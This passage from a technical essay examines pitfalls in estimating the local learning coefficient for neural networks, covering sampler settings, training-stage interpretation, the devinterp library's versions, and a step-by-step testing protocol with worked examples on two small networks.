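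The estimate can also depend on curvature, even when λ does not. Hoogland and colleagues write that the LLC "does not measure curvature", and illustrate this with the loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃², where λ is 1.5 for any positive a, b and c. But with the settings they used for their two-layer language model, γ = 100 and nβ of about 21.7, a perfect sampler would return 0.45 for this loss when all three constants are 1, and 1.22 when they are 10.

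### Reading every change during training as new structure

An estimate can change during training even if the network keeps computing the same function. For example, the network y = w₂w₁x, with loss ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², computes the same function at weights (1, 1) and (3, ⅓), and λ is ½ at both. The curvature across the valley is 2 at the first point and 9.1 at the second, so with the language-model settings above, the estimate would rise from 0.15 to 0.33 if training drifted from the first to the second.

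In a 2026 experiment on the toy model of superposition, a researcher trained 20 networks that differed only in random seed and looked for a late jump in effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the weights use, from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of the networks showed the textbook pattern of a plateau followed by a jump. In those, λ̂ was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. The features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, so the rise in λ̂ coincided with the jump in rank and not with the emergence of the features.

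The researcher then made the inputs less sparse, so that the network kept exactly two features and no transition could occur. The drift in λ̂ over training was about three times as large as in the original configuration. A large change in λ̂ is therefore poor evidence of a transition in this model. Transitions may still reliably produce a smaller change on top of the drift, but a quarter of 20 networks is only about five, which is too few to tell.

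The account of the experiment doesn't include the sampler settings. If localization was strong, much of the threefold difference in λ̂ could come from the scale of the loss. Sparsity is usually the probability that a feature is zero, so lowering it from 0.7 to 0.3 makes each feature active 70 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. This raises the associated curvatures by a factor of at least 2.3, and under strong localization λ̂ would grow by a similar factor. Running the sampler again with weaker localization would help test this explanation.

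The best evidence in favour of reading changes as structure comes from Hoogland and colleagues' language model, a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve of λ̂ over training, marked the points where it was nearly flat, and used them to divide training into stages. Then they looked for changes in what the network did:

- Up to step 900, it learned which token tends to follow which.
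- From 900 to 6,500, it learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions.
- From 6,500 to 8,500, it developed attention heads that look at the previous token. λ̂ fell during this stage.
- From 8,500 to 17,000, it developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the next token will be the same as last time.

They found no significant change in the fifth and last stage. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different seeds, but in three of them the last stage split into two.

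The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for "nearly flat". Hoogland and colleagues also chose the behavioural measurements when they already knew the stages, and with enough measurements something will change near almost any boundary. However, the induction heads were known from earlier work, and a result that repeats in five runs is unlikely to be due to chance. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the stages roughly coincide with significant changes, and that someone still has to interpret each change.

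Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more strictly in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They let the sampler move the weights of only one attention head at a time and plotted each head's estimate over training. When they clustered the curves automatically, the clusters matched the types of head they had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads that memorized more token sequences had higher estimates, while induction heads and other heads that follow simple rules had lower ones.

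Wang and colleagues then replaced the loss on general text with the loss on computer code. Two induction heads with nearly equal estimates on general text now had different ones, so they predicted that the head with the higher estimate specialized in patterns common in code. To test this, they disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate, these involved more punctuation and special characters. The estimate had led to a prediction that an independent method then confirmed, which is stronger evidence than finding a matching change afterwards.

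### Mistaking model complexity for task complexity

Because researchers describe λ as a measure of complexity, it is tempting to conclude that a network with a low estimate has learned a simple function. Lau and colleagues constructed a counterexample with a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1 and f₂ at w = 0.

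If the data come from f₂, the model's error near w = 0 is proportional to w⁸, so the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If the data come from f₁, the error near w = 1 is roughly proportional to 1 − w, so the minimum is quadratic and λ = ½. The coefficient is therefore eight times as large for f₁, the simple function.

If the average squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1 and we allow a squared error of 0.0001, then 56 percent of the parameter range gives a function within that error of f₂, but only 0.13 percent gives one within that error of f₁, so the lookup table is easier to specify in this model.

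Lau and colleagues were responding to Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse had described a 15-parameter model that represents polynomials up to degree four, arranged so that more parameters can vary freely around a complicated solution than around a simple one. A Bayesian learner using this model would tend to favor the complicated solution, even though the theory's assumptions hold. Skalse concluded that the theory can't by itself explain why neural networks generalize, because it doesn't show that their low-λ solutions are simple in the ordinary sense.

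Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, replied that λ measures how much it takes, within a particular model, to refine a parameter that is already almost right, and that it was never meant to measure a function's intrinsic complexity. In the same discussion, Skalse agreed on the mathematics and called it a "type error" to say that a function has a low coefficient, because the coefficient also depends on the model. Murfet accepted that some popular accounts could leave readers thinking the theory had explained generalization in neural networks.

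λ and simplicity may still tend to go together in real networks. Skalse thinks they almost certainly do and regards the polynomial example as pathological. Lau and colleagues suggest this is because the weights of a real network are more like the source code of a program than like a dial that blends two ready-made functions. This is an intuition, which they present as a direction for research.

In practice, the mistake is most likely when comparing architectures. In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes fitting a sinusoidal function with two models. A wide ReLU network memorized the data, while linear regression on sines and cosines generalized. The network had the lower estimate. Wide networks have a great deal of degeneracy, which lowers their coefficient, and the linear model has none, so the comparison mainly reflects the two architectures.

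### Turning a correlation with test loss into a law

The devinterp library includes a grokking example that computes λ̂ at checkpoints of a small network, using only its training data. The λ̂ curve closely follows the test loss, which looks very useful for anyone short of held-out data.

It also looks like something the theory predicts. For a Bayesian learner, Watanabe proved that the expected loss on new data is approximately

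L(w*) + λ/n,

so a lower λ means better generalization when L(w*) is the same. The researcher who published the plot pointed out three gaps between this result and the experiment. SGD isn't Bayesian learning, more training steps aren't the same as more examples, and the Bayesian error isn't quite the test loss.

The formula also suggests that λ/n describes only part of the improvement when a network groks. The population loss L(w*) is high before grokking, and most of the improvement is a fall in L(w*). In Lakkapragada's version of the task, guessing evenly among the 53 possible answers gives a loss of 3.97. For λ/n to be that large with 1,124 examples, λ would have to be about 4,460.

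Other quantities can follow the test loss just as well. In a repeat of the experiment, the overall size of the network's weights gave a very similar curve. Many properties of such a small network may change together when it groks.

In other networks the correlation changes sign. Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer got better at learning from its context as λ̂ rose. Later, as λ̂ fell, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

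Saghir and colleagues found that an estimate of the free energy rose along with the validation loss in an overfitted Fashion-MNIST classifier. They write that this "hints at" a measure of generalization that needs no test set, and that tentative wording roughly fits the evidence. A user could reasonably rely on such a measure for a task and architecture where it has been checked against held-out data, but not for a new task or architecture.

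### When relative comparisons are safe

The usual defence of λ̂ is that how estimates rank and change matters more than their absolute values. Lau and colleagues find the estimates most useful for comparing "models with shared context", where they vary one factor and hold the rest constant. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their values are accurate but have reason to trust how the estimates rank two heads.

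Cases with known answers partly support this. The modular addition estimates described earlier, from Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, scaled correctly even though they were too large by about a factor of two. Estimates for deep linear networks were often in the right order even at step sizes that made the values inaccurate.

Such a comparison requires the same sampler settings, including nβ, the chain length and the way the software computes the baseline. Even then the order can be wrong, because a network with fewer but steeper directions can get a higher estimate than one with a larger λ, as the earlier example of two bowls showed. Repeating the comparison with a weaker spring and a longer chain tests for this. If the order changes, the conclusion holds only at the original scale.

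The points being compared also have to be similar, and two fully trained networks with the same architecture and similar losses are good candidates. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one is riskier, because a remaining slope in the loss lowers the early estimate by an unknown amount. The definition of the loss can matter too. Hoogland and colleagues computed their estimates with two versions of the regression loss. Both versions put the checkpoints in the same order, but one gave a noticeably higher value for the final checkpoint.

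Finally, the comparison needs several training runs. If a quarter of runs show a clean jump, as in the toy-model experiment, someone who trains five networks has a 76 percent chance of seeing at least one. The share of runs that show the jump is therefore more informative than a plot of the best run.

Repeating the sampler on one trained network shows how much the estimate varies with the sampler's seed, but not how much it would vary if the network were trained again. Hoogland and colleagues found that the standard deviation across sampler seeds was only 4.2, averaged over training. They also reused the same noise and batches at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother because neighbouring checkpoints share much of their random error. A smooth curve can therefore still be off by a similar amount at every checkpoint. In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues changed the initialization,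 the training run and the sampler's noise together in each of five repeats, so their error bars include all three sources of variation.

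## How much can be left to the software, and what must the user understand?

People who work on the estimator have given users different advice about how much they need to know. A November 2023 guide for people who want to improve the estimator says everyone else can use the library for their own projects without knowing all the details. Earlier that year, in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden called the method "a research tool, not a plug-and-play observable printing press". They told users to expect annoying tuning and estimates that are negative, infinite or strangely high.

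The two positions differ less than they seem to. The guide mostly explains Watanabe's free-energy argument, so that is the theory it lets users skip. It doesn't cover sampling, but it calls sampling very important and notes that good tutorials already exist. A user who follows this advice still has to learn how to run a sampler.

The number of users without that background may grow. Jesse Hoogland, director of Timaeus, told Filan that his group uses the learning coefficient "all over the place" and hopes eventually to hand its techniques to AI labs and policymakers (*Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*).

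### From version 1 to version 2

Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Wang (2024) told users in the library's first documentation, *Welcome to devinterp's documentation!*, not to expect things to work on a first attempt, and called LLC estimation "more of an art than a science". For version 2, released in 2026, Timaeus replaced both warnings with the sentence "All sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters" and a link to a separate guide on choosing them.

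Timaeus's example code also changed. The version 1.2 example calculated nβ from the user's data loader, while the version 2 quick start sets nβ to 30 for any dataset. Someone who copies one example and later the other may estimate a different quantity without noticing.

The quick start doesn't set γ or the burn-in, or show how the library computes the baseline, so users need to look these up in their installed version. Python's `inspect.signature` shows the defaults of a function's named arguments. The loss trace gives a second check on the burn-in, because its length equals the number of draws times the steps between draws, plus the burn-in. If 200 draws give a trace of 700 steps and 400 draws give 1,100, there are two steps per draw and 300 steps of burn-in.

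Results can also change between versions of the library. According to Timaeus' *Releases*, version 1.3.0 corrected the random seeds for the chains and the baseline loss, so old seeds no longer reproduce old results. The baseline loss needed a seed, which suggests that the library computed it on a random sample of the data. Version 1.0.0 fixed two problems in the acceptance-rate code.

### Three kinds of knowledge

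It helps to distinguish between running a sampler, understanding the estimator's formula, and knowing the algebraic geometry behind λ. Running a sampler means choosing a step size, judging whether a chain has settled, and comparing chains. Understanding the formula means knowing that λ̂ is nβ times a loss gap, that γ and nβ help define the quantity being estimated, and that w* should be a minimum. The geometry covers exact coefficients, multiplicities, and the proofs.

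*Learn about SLT*, a reading guide to singular learning theory, makes a similar division. Its applied path goes through papers on the estimator to example notebooks, while its theoretical path leads to Watanabe's 2009 monograph, which it describes as "not an easy book to read." The applied path has no general introduction to Monte Carlo sampling, which a machine-learning engineer may need more than the monograph.

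The table matches failures from the earlier sections with the knowledge most likely to have prevented them.

| Failure | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|
| Chains too short for shallow directions | Running a sampler |
| One untuned setting for networks of very different depth | Running a sampler |
| A step size copied to a different nβ or update rule | Running a sampler |
| A baseline from a single batch, with nβ in the thousands | The formula |
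| A stiffer spring used to hide a negative estimate | The formula |
| Comparing estimates made with different settings | The formula |
| Counting the Hessian trace as independent evidence | The formula |
| Explaining low estimates for polynomials by singularities | The formula, and λ = d/2 for non-degenerate minima |
| Checking an estimate against the smallest λ of any global minimum | The geometry |
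| Correcting for a logarithmic error where the multiplicity is 1 | The geometry |

Only the last two need the geometry, and they matter only to people who test or correct the estimator, so the guide is right that most users can skip the proofs. But users who also skip the formula can't tell when a smooth, repeatable curve measures the wrong thing.

People who understand the geometry can still make ordinary sampling mistakes. Lau and colleagues know the theory as well as anyone, yet their published advice on acceptance rates is backwards. A short test of the code catches such mistakes more reliably than further study of the theory.

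Understanding the formula also lets users adapt the method. For checkpoints in the middle of training, where the loss still slopes, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the initial gradient. The loss has no slope at w* along those directions, which removes the main cause of negative estimates. In a quadratic bowl, leaving out one direction lowers the estimate by at most ½. Even with the restriction, w* may not be a minimum, because the loss may curve downward in some of the remaining directions.

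### A working protocol

1. Compute the baseline on the full dataset, then run gradient descent from w* without noise. Multiply the drop in loss by nβ. If the result isn't small compared with the estimate, w* isn't close enough to a minimum for that nβ.
2. Run the same code on a loss whose answer is known.
3. Sweep ε and nβ. Look for a plateau, then check it by doubling the number of steps, with and without halving ε.
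4. Plot the loss and the squared distance from w* for every chain, and look up any symptoms in the earlier table.
5. Use at least four chains with different seeds. If the claim is about a training method, train several networks as well.
6. Vary γ by factors of ten in both directions.
7. Fix all the settings, and only then estimate the networks to be compared.
8. Report the settings and the results of the checks.

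For the second step, a good first test is the loss 2 + ½Σx_i² with 100 parameters and w* at zero. Its true λ is 50, but a correct sampler shouldn't return 50. With exact gradients, nβ = 30, γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the earlier formulas give 48.8 once the chain has settled. Other outputs point to particular faults:

| Output | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0 | The sampler adds no noise |
| 11.9 | γ is 100 |
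| 40.9 | The average covers the first 200 steps, with no burn-in |
| 50.4 | There is no localization |
| 108.8 | The code doesn't subtract the baseline |

Distinguishing 48.8 from 50.4 takes about 34,000 recorded steps, which reduce the standard error to 0.3. Running them takes little time on such a small problem.

Version 2 of the library is designed to take a language model and text, so this test needs a custom function for evaluating the loss, which the user can pass to `sample_single_chain()`. For the sweep tool in version 1, Timaeus lists an option to draw a known λ as a plane through the plot, which makes a mismatch easy to see.

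Testing on a quadratic gives little information about how the estimator behaves at degenerate minima. To test those, the user can use a loss that sums u²v² over 100 separate pairs of variables. The true coefficient is 50, but the estimate should be about 33 at nβ = 30 and γ = 1. The deep linear networks of Hitchcock and Hoogland are a harder test and closer in size to real models.

### The protocol on two small networks

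Suppose we want to know which of two trained networks has the higher coefficient λ. Each has 30 weights, a baseline loss of 0.3120 and a roughly quadratic loss near w*. Network A has ten directions with curvature 20, ten with curvature 0.5 and ten exactly flat, so its λ is 10. Network B has 14 directions with curvature 20, two with curvature 0.5 and 14 exactly flat, so its λ is 8. The user doesn't know any of this. The estimates below are the averages that the earlier formulas predict for exact gradients.

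The quick start's settings (ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and four chains of 200 draws) give estimates of 9.1 for A and 8.8 for B, assuming γ = 1, one step per draw and no burn-in. The gap is 0.3 when it should be about 2. The step size inflates the contribution of the steep directions by 18 percent, which raises B's estimate more, and 200 steps are too few to explore the shallow directions, which lowers A's more. The random error in the difference is about 0.6, so a run with these settings would rank the networks in the wrong order roughly three times in ten.

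When the user follows the protocol, gradient descent without noise lowers each network's loss by 0.0001. This shifts the estimates by 0.003 at nβ = 30, which is negligible, but by about 0.5 at nβ = 4,621. The code passes the known-answer test.

The sweep leads to ε = 0.0002, with 2,000 burn-in steps and 8,000 recorded steps. Four such chains take 50 times as many updates as the quick start. The estimates are now 9.8 and 8.1, with standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.15. Halving ε and doubling the number of steps changes each estimate by only about 0.1.

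For network A, the loss trace levels off near 0.64 and varies by about 0.10, as expected for an estimate of 9.8 at nβ = 30. The squared distance from w* keeps growing, from about 4 to about 9 during the recorded steps, but doubling the length of the run does not change the estimate, so the growth comes from movement along flat directions.

The remaining runs change nβ or γ.

| Run | Network A | Network B |
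|---|---|---|
| Quick start settings, γ = 1, no burn-in | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| nβ = 30, γ = 1, ε = 0.0002, long chains | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| The same with half the step size and twice the steps | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| nβ = 300, ε = 0.00002 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| γ = 0.1 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| γ = 10 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| γ = 100 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| True λ | 10 | 8 |

At γ = 100, B has the higher estimate, because localization that strong hides most of the shallow directions and B has more steep ones. At γ = 10 and below, A has the higher estimate, and below γ = 1 both estimates barely change. The user can fairly say that A has the higher estimate under weak localization. Saying that A has the higher λ is a slightly stronger claim, because directions too shallow for any of these runs to detect could still change the order.

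A report of the result for A might read: "We used plain SGLD, with the gradient multiplied by ε/2 and noise of variance ε. We computed gradients on the full dataset and set nβ = 30, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0002. We ran four chains of 10,000 steps, discarded the first 2,000 steps of each, and removed no chains. The baseline loss on the full dataset was 0.3120, and further descent could still lower it by 0.0001. We obtained λ̂ = 9.8 ± 0.3. The order of A and B by λ̂ was the same for γ from 0.1 to 10 but reversed at γ = 100."

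For a real network, the report should also include the library version, the seeds, the batch size, the data and loss function, which weights the sampler moved, and the rule for removing chains. Some published results, including those of Lakkapragada and of Saghir and colleagues, are hard to interpret because settings are missing.

### What software could take over

A library could automate most of the protocol. It could compute the baseline on the full dataset, run the noiseless descent, include a known-answer test and save every setting with the result. It could also double the number of steps and print a warning if the estimate changed. Some of this automation already exists. Version 1 of devinterp has a sweep tool, and a separate package by danmackinlay can run combinations of model sizes and sampler settings from one command.

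Choosing the step size automatically is harder. In *Efficient and generalizable tuning strategies for stochastic gradient MCMC*, Coullon, South and Nemeth (2023) wrote that no principled, automated way to tune these samplers existed, and they proposed some strategies. *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) may help. It analyses the algorithms one step at a time and predicts their long-run behaviour better than analyses that treat them as continuous motion, an approximation that can be inaccurate for large steps or batches. The analysis was designed to give reliable uncertainty estimates, so its predictions would still need to be tested at the degenerate minima that matter for the LLC.

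Better tuning would bring the sampler closer to its target distribution, but γ and nβ help define that target. An automatic tuner allowed to change them could make every diagnostic look good by choosing a large γ, because a chain confined to a small region settles quickly. The user therefore has to choose γ and nβ based on how fine a structure they want to study.

The user also has to decide which data and weights the question is about, whether a checkpoint from the middle of training is close enough to a minimum, and whether two networks are similar enough to compare. Software could have produced every estimate in the table for networks A and B, including the reversal at γ = 100, but someone would still have had to decide whether the shallow directions should count toward the estimate.
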